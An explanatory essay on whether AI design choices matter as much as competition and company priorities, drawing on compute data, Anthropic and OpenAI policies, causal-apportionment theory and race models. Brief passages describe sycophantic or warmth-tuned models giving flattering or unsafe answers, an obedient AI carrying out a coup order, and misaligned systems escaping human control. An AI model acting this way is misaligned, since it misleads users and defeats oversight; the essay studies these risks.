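# How much AI design choices matter compared with competition and company priorities

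## What are the three factors, and how does each affect outcomes?

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their effects on the world depend on competition among companies and among states, the priorities of each company's leaders, and the design choices that determine how a system behaves. Researchers disagree about how much design choices matter once competition and leaders' priorities have taken effect. The answer bears on whether a person who wants AI to turn out well should spend a career improving the behaviour of particular systems or working on rules that change what every company finds profitable.

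All three factors can affect how much computing capacity an AI company gives to safety research. Suppose a company's leaders plan to double that amount, but a rival releases a stronger model, customers start to leave, and the leaders use the extra capacity to catch up instead. At another company facing the same rival, a chief executive who worries more about catastrophe keeps to the plan and accepts the lost sales. Leaders at either company might also have asked an AI system for advice first. If its developers had trained it to point out long-term risks, it might have described what the company would give up by cutting safety work, whereas a system trained mainly to please would more likely have praised whichever plan the leaders already preferred.

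### Compute and its uses

The industry calls computing capacity *compute*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the chips, software and data centres developers need to build and run AI systems.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) sorts a company's compute into three uses: serving customers, by running models that answer their questions or write their code; capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods; and safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. All three run on the same chips, so an hour of chip time spent on safety research neither earns revenue nor advances the next model. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and reported that demand had historically exceeded the compute available. Under those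 conditions, more compute for safety always means less for another use. The compute is less interchangeable than the phrase suggests, though, since Anthropic also warned that it might end up holding leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to its needs.

Percentages of compute are misleading unless the reader knows what total they refer to. In Gan's baseline allocation, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. Safety research therefore gets 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute. Published figures use both totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers only research compute, for one week. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) covers Anthropic's whole compute bill, less than a third of which went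 to serving customers.

The categories are also hard to separate. Work on why a model makes mistakes may make it both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for an exact test and prefer to count doubtful work as capability research, partly because companies might otherwise relabel their work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, put idle chips and safeguard classifiers, the programs that screen a model's traffic for misuse, on separate lines. Two accountants could therefore honestly report different safety shares for the same company.

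### Competition, priorities and design

Competition is rivalry between companies or states for customers, money, talent or military advantage, or to reach a new capability first. It affects safety mainly by discouraging caution. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Investors add to the pressure. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, both preparing to sell shares to the public, needed a steady run of better models to justify their valuations. They also had to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

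Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) dropped that pledge in the third version, released on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The executive's explanation suggests that competition influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, since a company that wants to go faster for its own reasons also has cause to blame its rivals.

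Rivalry between states works in much the same way. American companies and policymakers fear that China would take the lead if they slowed down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

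Competition can lower safety or raise it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that commercial incentives spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the dangers more acute. He contrasts this with a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Customers who refuse to buy unreliable systems would favour a race to the top, but a company has much less reason to join one when the harms fall on people who are not its customers.

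Company priorities are what leaders devote compute, staff and time to, and which risks they accept. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models and adopted safety monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20 percent, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. Competition alone does not explain the difference, because the two companies compete in the same market, but each was judging its own models, which may have had different problems. In an earlier example, OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, over the next four years.

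Ownership rules affect how freely leaders can act on such priorities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of the board, and a founders' company that will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. Outside shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, though customers can still leave.

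Design choices are the technical decisions that determine how an AI system behaves. They include its training data and methods, the written principles behind its training, the filters around it, the instructions it receives before a user types anything (the *system prompt*), and how several AI agents are arranged to work together. For example, filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite.

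Developers also choose how an AI responds to what it notices while doing its job. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that manages logistics for a multinational company and spots a suspicious pattern of orders for DNA samples and laboratory equipment, all to one address. The buyer belongs to a doomsday cult and wants to make a bioweapon. The AI contacts the authorities if its developers trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if they trained it only to do its job.

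Some decisions depend on both company priorities and design. Leaders decide whether to pay for a filter and how many wrongly blocked customers they will tolerate, while engineers decide how the filter works. A good enough filter may wrongly block so few customers that leaders face much less of a trade-off.

### From written principles to behaviour

MacAskill and Davidson use *AI character* to mean the stable behavioural dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations, such as how honest or obedient it is and in what circumstances. The term covers the whole working system, including its system prompt and filters, and can apply to a group of AIs that function as one. A system that rigidly followed a fixed set of rules would also have a character, since the term doesn't imply any resemblance to a person.

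A *model specification* is a company's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A system's character is how it behaves, and training matches it to the specification only imperfectly. Developers train models on mathematical objectives that capture only part of what they want. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a model that learns to predict the next word when its developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful information. Safety training can also fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs, such as requests in a language that was rare in the training data.

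*Alignment* is a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The relevant intentions may be those of developers, users or society as a whole, depending on the context. *Misalignment*, in the sense most relevant to catastrophe, is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. A system without this kind of misalignment can still do great harm if its developers intended it to follow instructions and a harmful person gives them.

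### How the factors act on one another

In the simplest account, the three factors form a chain. Competition limits a company's options, its leaders choose among them, and designers carry out the choice. The outcome then depends on how the system behaves and how people use it. For example, users may prefer a sycophantic assistant, which flatters or validates them even when that means giving inaccurate or harmful information. If they do, a company that trains out the sycophancy may lose some of them to a rival, and its leaders decide whether to accept that loss. Designers then change the training data or the kinds of answer that training rewards, which makes the assistant franker or more agreeable when a user asks, for instance, whether to stop taking a medicine. Any harm depends on whether the user acts on the reply.

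A leader's choice can change by the time it reaches users. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. A leader who asked for warmth and approved the release after checking the scores would have given users a model quite different from the one intended.

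Design choices also influence company decisions, because a safety method with less overhead is easier to keep under competitive pressure. If engineers cut the overhead of monitoring from 20 percent to 2 percent, leaders could keep monitoring in a market so competitive that they would otherwise have dropped it.

Leaders can also try to change the competition they face. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). A rule that limited every competing company at once would free each of them from the fear of losing ground by acting alone. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its compute and says it would expect the numbers to shift if there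 were coordination on pace. If that is right, its present division of compute partly reflects what its rivals are doing.

Finally, AI systems can influence the people who make the decisions. MacAskill and Davidson expect future AIs to advise political leaders and chief executives. In MacAskill's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that AI could also influence people more widely, as those who spend much of their time with AI models pick up some of the models' behaviour.

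Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate. The figure is weak evidence of influence over priorities, because leading a piece of research is very different from deciding how much research to fund. Still, a system that chooses which experiments to run and which problems to report affects what leaders know when they set priorities.

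### Three kinds of outcome

The most visible outcome is how AI systems treat their users from day to day, including whether they flatter people or refuse reasonable requests. This behaviour may matter across hundreds of millions of conversations, even though it rarely matters much in one. Designers can change it directly, sometimes just by editing a system prompt, and quickly see the result. Customers can see it too, so competition also affects it.

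Gan models catastrophe from misaligned systems as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger rises with capability, because a stronger model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. Unlike with flattery, the speed of capability research matters here. When it slows, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives, although people also live longer with the risks of existing systems. Competition and the division of compute both affect that timing. Design also matters, because it affects whether training instils the goals that developers intended. Amodei (2026) cites both kinds of cause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back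 when something looks wrong.

Who holds power is a separate outcome, and an obedient AI can make it worse. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who plans a coup and tells the AI managing the build-up of a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. An AI that obeys the law itself, but has no rule against creating AIs that break it, carries out the order, while an AI with a different character refuses and reports him. The compliant AI behaves as its developers trained it to and has no hidden goal of its own. Competition also affects who holds power, because it helps determine whether one company or country has the strongest systems or several do.

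A factor can strongly affect one of these outcomes and have little effect on another. A new system prompt might remove most of a chatbot's flattery without changing the chance of a coup. A law that slowed every company equally would give safety researchers more time, but it wouldn't make any chatbot more honest.

MacAskill and Davidson think AI character will have a large effect on how the future goes, even though competition and human instructions limit which characters companies can build and users will see. The main objection, in their view, is that these limits leave differences in character with only a marginal effect, and that market forces and leaders' priorities matter far more.

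## What does it mean for one factor to matter more than another?

The objection that market forces and leaders' priorities matter far more than AI character is ambiguous, because one cause can matter more than another in several senses. In *Causal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Robert Strassfeld examines what it can mean to say that one cause of a harm was more important than another, because courts sometimes have to apportion responsibility. Someone who makes this claim about AI may mean that a factor explains more of the observed variation, that changing it would change the outcome more, or that people can in practice do more about it.

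An invented example keeps these meanings apart. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe from a company's systems depends only on how fierce its competition is and how good its design choices are:

| | Weak design | Good design |
|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition | 40% | 30% |
| Mild competition | 20% | 4% |

### Variation, effect and practical influence

A researcher who knows the risk at each of several thousand companies but has never seen the table might compare the factors by how much of the variance in risk (a standard measure of spread) each one explains. Suppose half the companies have weak design and half have good design. If half of each group also faces fierce competition, competition explains about 75 percent of the variance, design explains about 24 percent, and the interaction between them explains the rest. If instead 99 percent of each group faces fierce competition, competition's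 share drops to about 17 percent and design's rises to about 83 percent. Every number in the table is the same, but competition now explains little of the variance because it hardly varies between companies.

The leading AI companies look more like the second case, because they share a market. Competition therefore does little to explain why OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 and Anthropic did not, but weaker competition might have changed what both companies did.

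A researcher needs the table itself to learn how much changing a factor would change the outcome. Milder competition lowers the risk by 20 points if design is weak and by 26 if it is good. Good design lowers the risk by 10 points under fierce competition and by 16 under mild competition. Competition therefore has the larger effect in this example, whichever design the company has.

Competition's larger effect doesn't settle what anyone should work on. A campaigner with a 2 percent chance of winning a law that makes competition mild reduces the expected risk by about half a point at most. An engineer who can move a company a tenth of the way from weak to good design reduces it by a full point under fierce competition, if risk falls in proportion to the improvement. The engineer should therefore stay in engineering. But a legislator who needs one more vote to pass such a law should work on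 passing it.

Geneticists have long argued about a similar confusion. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation, in a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974) criticises people who treat heritability as a guide to how well a treatment would work. Lewontin points out that a trait with a heritability of 1.0, the maximum, can still change completely after a simple change in the environment, and that otherwise nobody could ever cure an inborn error of metabolism. The philosopher Northcott extends the criticism, arguing that analysis of variance, the statistical method behind such figures, is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes at all.

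### Why interacting causes have no unique shares

We can sometimes divide an effect among its causes. Lewontin writes that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. The wall needs both, so we can't measure how much of it each man contributed.

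Physics has cases like the first wall. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, a 1988 essay, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because separate laws give the gravitational and electrical forces. Physicists can calculate each force without knowing the other, and the sum of the two determines the particle's acceleration.

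The invented risks do not add up in this way. Starting from 40 percent, good design alone removes 10 points and mild competition alone removes 20, so adding the two effects would give a risk of 10 percent when both change, but the risk in the table is 4 percent. The extra 6-point reduction might arise because a company with good testing tools gets more use out of them when no rival is hurrying it. That reduction depends on both changes, so the table gives no basis for assigning it to one factor or the other.

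Analysis of variance replaces a question about one outcome with a question about differences within a population. It splits each individual's deviation from the average into parts for genes, environment, their interaction and a remainder. Lewontin objects that this split describes only one population at one time, because the part for environment depends on which genes are common and the part for genes depends on which environments are common. The method also cannot distinguish a factor that has no effect from a powerful one that did not vary.

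According to Lewontin, researchers need the *norm of reaction*, a record of the outcome that each combination of genes and environment would produce. The table of four risks is a very small norm of reaction. A larger one may show that a trait barely responds to its environment across the range that a species usually meets but responds strongly outside it. By analogy, records of AI companies under the competition they have faced so far may be of little use for predicting how they would behave in a wartime race.

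Even a full table can leave the causes unclear. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between effects and measurable factors. A farmer may know that a crop grows taller in one location without knowing whether rain or soil made the difference. "Fierce competition" is a similarly vague label. A researcher who found that companies in less competitive markets were safer would still have to work out whether the cause was the number of rivals, pressure from investors or something else. A law aimed at the wrong cause might achieve nothing.

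### Dividing the credit anyway

People often want a single number for each factor despite all this, and game theory offers one. Moving from the worst corner of the table to the best lowers the risk by 36 points. If design improves first, it accounts for 10 of those points and competition for the other 26. If competition eases first, it accounts for 20 and design for 16. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, is the average over every possible order:

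- Design: (10 + 16) / 2 = 13 points
- Competition: (20 + 26) / 2 = 23 points

The two values add up to 36, as they should. In effect, the method splits the 6 points of interaction equally between the two factors. With three factors, it would average over six orders, but the arithmetic would otherwise be the same.

However, the even split is a convention about fairness that gives equal weight to both orders, even if one of them is very unlikely. If engineers can improve design this year but no treaty could ease competition for a decade, good design adds 10 points during that decade, not the average of 13.

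The shares also depend on how far each factor moves. Suppose that "reckless" design, worse than weak, carries a risk of 60 percent under fierce competition and 40 percent under mild competition. Separately, suppose that a wartime race carries a risk of 70 percent with weak design and 60 percent with good design. Repeating the calculation from each of these new starting points, with mild competition and good design still at the end, gives:

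| Range of change | Total fall in risk | Credit to design | Credit to competition | Design's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to good design, fierce to mild competition | 36 points | 13 | 23 | 36% |
| Reckless to good design, fierce to mild competition | 56 points | 33 | 23 | 59% |
| Weak to good design, wartime to mild competition | 66 points | 13 | 53 | 20% |

Competition accounts for 23 points in both of the first two rows, but it is the larger factor in the first and the smaller one in the second, because the second row includes worse designs. Two people could therefore agree on every risk in the example and still disagree about which factor matters more, if they compare different ranges of designs. The chatbots now on sale cover a fairly narrow range. MacAskill and Davidson compare an AI that builds an illegal regiment for a general with one that reports the plan, and this much wider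 range makes design look more important.

The choice of scale also affects the answer. Good design removes a quarter of the risk under fierce competition and four fifths of it under mild competition. Averaging these proportional reductions on a logarithmic scale gives design 41 percent of the credit instead of 36 percent.

### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI?

A dispute about Anthropic in November 2026 shows the same difficulty with real data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between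 March 2024 and October 2025. They also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

Both figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the 80 percent figure was reached.

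METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, which companies use to produce the models themselves, did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute on which researchers test their ideas. If AI helps them produce ideas and code faster, they have more experiments to run, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli represents this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

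software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work by people and AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold speed-up means AI help is as valuable as having employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour. If R&D compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But the extra labour also makes each unit of compute more useful. If the price of compute is constant, a company that buys compute until the last unit is worth only what it costs will double its compute too. That speeds up progress by a further factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37, so progress is exactly twice as fast overall.

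Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, divides the credit on a logarithmic scale, with 55 percent going to AI and 45 percent to compute. METR credited 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, and dividing that share the same way attributes 44 percent of the whole acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute. The remaining 20 percent is unexplained.

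One objection is that compute gets more expensive as a company uses more of it. Anthropic has to buy extra chips or take them away from training and customers, giving up more valuable uses as it takes more. If costs rose steeply, the company would add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli calculates that for AI to get 80 percent of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of an additional unit of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its R&D compute. If labour and compute depend on each other more strongly than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below 75 percent even if that cost rises fourfold with each doubling. One researcher's remark fits this stronger dependence: "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

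Anthropic might also have been slow to move its compute. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely, because AI would reach 80 percent only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and frontier companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute. METR's figure would also hold if the formula put 90 percent of the weight on labour. But companies appear to spend less on research staff than on R&D compute. If they spend on each in proportion to what it contributes, this suggests that labour's weight is below 55 percent.

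All of this concerns what Anthropic had reason to do, and a record of how much compute it used for R&D would be better evidence. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures show that Anthropic could obtain a great deal of compute, but they cover every use, including serving customers. Tadepalli's argument also requires R&D compute to have grown faster after October 2025 than before, because growth at the same rate would already have contributed to the earlier rate of progress and could not explain why progress sped up.

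Cotra estimates that AI would have to make labour about four to nine times as productive to double overall progress at the start, and perhaps ten times as productive by now. This assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weight and that compute grows no faster than before. If compute instead rose in step with labour, a two- to threefold gain would be enough at the start. Anthropic staff report a gain of about twelvefold, which seems to favour a large direct role for AI, but these reports are informal, and people may easily misjudge how much faster they are working.

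Even if the missing record confirmed that Anthropic had doubled its R&D compute because of AI, METR and Tadepalli could still credit AI with different shares of the gain. Without the improvement in AI, Anthropic would have had neither the extra labour nor a reason to buy the extra compute, so AI would be responsible for their combined effect. If AI had improved but a regulator had frozen R&D compute, progress would have been 1.46 times as fast instead of twice as fast, so slightly more than half of the gain would have disappeared. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the compute it led Anthropic to buy, which would be reasonable if the question were how much of the gain depended on AI improving.

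The most useful answer depends on the decision. A regulator considering a cap on R&D compute needs to know what would happen if AI kept improving but compute did not grow. Tadepalli thinks the result strengthens the case for such a cap. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the doubling counts only if it is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. If a company adds compute because AI has made its researchers faster, the added compute fits both descriptions.

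The same problem affects comparisons between competition and company priorities. Suppose a rival's new model leads a chief executive to cut safety research. If the comparison keeps the chief executive's priorities fixed, competition appears to have had no effect. If it lets those priorities change in response to the rival, it attributes the cut to competition, and attributing part of the cut to the chief executive as well would count the same harm twice. Gan's decomposition of the risk from racing also has to account for this overlap.

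### Testing a claim about relative weight

Anyone who claims that one factor matters more than another should first name the outcome, since the answer may be different for flattery by an AI than for a coup involving AI. They should also say how they measure the outcome, because each factor's share of the effect can depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as proportional reductions.

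The person should then say how much each factor is assumed to change. "Design has only a marginal effect" might be true of the difference between two current assistants but false of the difference between an AI that obeys every order and one that refuses to help with a coup. A fair comparison uses changes that could plausibly happen over the same period, or that would take similar resources to bring about.

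Finally, the claim needs to be clear about what stays fixed and what may change in response. In the invented example, "good design lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 points while competition stays fierce" meets all three requirements, while "design accounts for 36 percent of the risk," which comes from the same table, meets none.

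## How much risk does competition add in economic models?

Economists use models to study how much risk competition adds, because nobody can rerun the AI industry with less of it. They write down what each company wants and what it can choose, then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no company gains by changing its own choice alone. The risk added by competition is the risk in that equilibrium minus the risk the companies would accept if they decided together. Economists who have worked this out generally find that competition can add a lot of risk, but they disagree about whether a third rival increases the risk further.

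### Why teams cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

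Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them have settled on the same safety level. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε, which would raise its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because the race is worth s on average to the winner and s(1 − e) to a loser. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, so the expected cost is ε/n. Cutting pays until the two are equal, at

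s = μ/(en)

Teams choose total safety if the maximum capability, μ, is at least enmity, e, times the number of teams, n. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, that chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Adding teams doesn't change how much a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning. But each team becomes less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, and it has less reason to be careful.

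In this example, either halving the enmity or doubling μ is enough to make both teams take every precaution. Doubling μ makes ability count for more and cutting corners for less. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards kinds of AI for which risk-taking brings little advantage. If such kinds exist, a technical choice could make the race safer.

Knowing more about rivals increases the danger. Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by accepting a safety level Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then get s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it loses, so it does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e. The leader prevents this by cutting its own safety to Δ/e, which is close to zero if the two teams are nearly equal in capability.

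With μ = 2 and full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With half the enmity and a maximum capability of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

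The result about information depends on the assumption that the smallest advantage decides the race. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead assume that the stronger side only has better odds. Rivals still cut safety when they learn that they are close, but they compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge, unless small leads are nearly decisive. The assumption of better odds seems to fit AI companies better, since they release models within weeks of each other without any of them winning outright.

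Sharing the prize also lowers the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the companies pledge half and see such a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity drops from 1 to 0.625, and the 42 percent in the table drops to 28 percent. The companies would still have to trust the winner to keep its promise once it had enormous profits.

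### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the risk can be highest with two rivals. Each player chooses how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology more competitive, but beyond an unknown threshold it destroys everyone, no matter who owns it, so the danger depends only on the least restrained technology. A player who is more careful than a rival loses ground without making anyone safer, so all players end up choosing the same level of freedom.

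The player who most wants to win determines how low that level can be. In such a race, the caution of every other chief executive makes no difference, which limits the influence of company priorities. Polborn begins with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere. If Compton had been in charge of one of two rival projects, his caution would not have made the world safer if the other had gone ahead.

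In Polborn's model, a small loosening of restraint raises a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This factor is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 4/25 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. The expected harm from recklessness also falls, but more slowly, because a player's own technology can destroy it whether or not it wins. If the prize is small compared with the value of survival, players are therefore most reckless when there are only two. But if a small advantage nearly always decides the contest, players abandon all restraint even for a trivial prize.

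Armstrong and colleagues get a different answer largely because, in their model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Several companies now run highly capable systems at the same time, which looks more like Polborn's assumption.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people, is more dangerous when more companies compete. In the paper's model, each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it does. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its portion to speed, so the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety.

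They also find that companies expect to benefit from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above that size, companies still race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company even if it had left the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

As an invented example, suppose winning is worth 10 to a company, losing is worth 0, a catastrophe is worth −100, and whoever builds AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing one. Even the winner's expected payoff is negative, at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. But if a company drops out and its rivals continue, its expected payoff is −20, compared with −18.4 if it stays in with a one-in-five chance of winning. It therefore stays in, and so do its rivals, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI.

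Extra resources for each company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few companies, extra resources can lower the risk because developers spend some of them on safety. A government that limited compute in such a market could delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can sometimes help.

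### Releasing too early or too late

Companies also compete over when to release a finished system. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies, each with a system that may be unsafe. A company can release its system now, which reveals whether it is safe, or wait and run private tests, which may be wrong. Releasing first wins a larger share of the market. A company pays for only part of any harm it causes, and it can withdraw a system that proves dangerous.

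The model assumes that early release loses money on average at first, so the only reason to do it is the later benefit. If private tests are perfect, two companies deciding together would wait, because they would learn nothing more from release. Competing companies may both release anyway to protect their market share. The incentive to release early is stronger when their systems are similar. A company with a safe system then probably has a rival with a safe system too, and a head start is most valuable against a rival that will stay in the market.

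Competition can also lead companies to release early less often than would maximize their joint profits. If private tests are poor and the systems are nearly identical, each company can learn most of what it needs to know from its rival's release, so each would like the other to go first and take the risk. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to releasing early too rarely, and finally neither releases early, with or without competition.

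Making companies pay for harm does not remove the risk from competition. A single company's incentives match society's when its share of the harm it pays for equals its profit's share of the total benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain twice as much as the company earns, it should pay for a third of the harm. Two companies under this rule might still release too early because each fears losing customers to the other. Choi and colleagues describe some cases in which a company releases early only because it expects its rival to do so.

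### When rivals can restrain each other

Rivals can sometimes hold back without a law or contract. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change their speed at any moment, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than a company at full speed. A disaster is possible only while the more capable company is ahead of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

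Suppose safety knowledge advances half as fast as a racing company's capability. Each unit of a company's own capability raises the logarithm of its profit by 2, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by 1. If both companies race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains an extra half unit of capability per unit of time, and the logarithm of its profit grows faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the effective hazard, a kind of average danger from racing, is below 0.5, both are better off racing, and they don't keep pace with safety in any equilibrium. But a company that considers only its own speed sees a gain of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard reaches 1.

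Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and restraint are stable. Each company would prefer joint restraint, but neither can achieve it alone if the other is determined to race. In one example in this range, a leader that slows down for a while against such a rival gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

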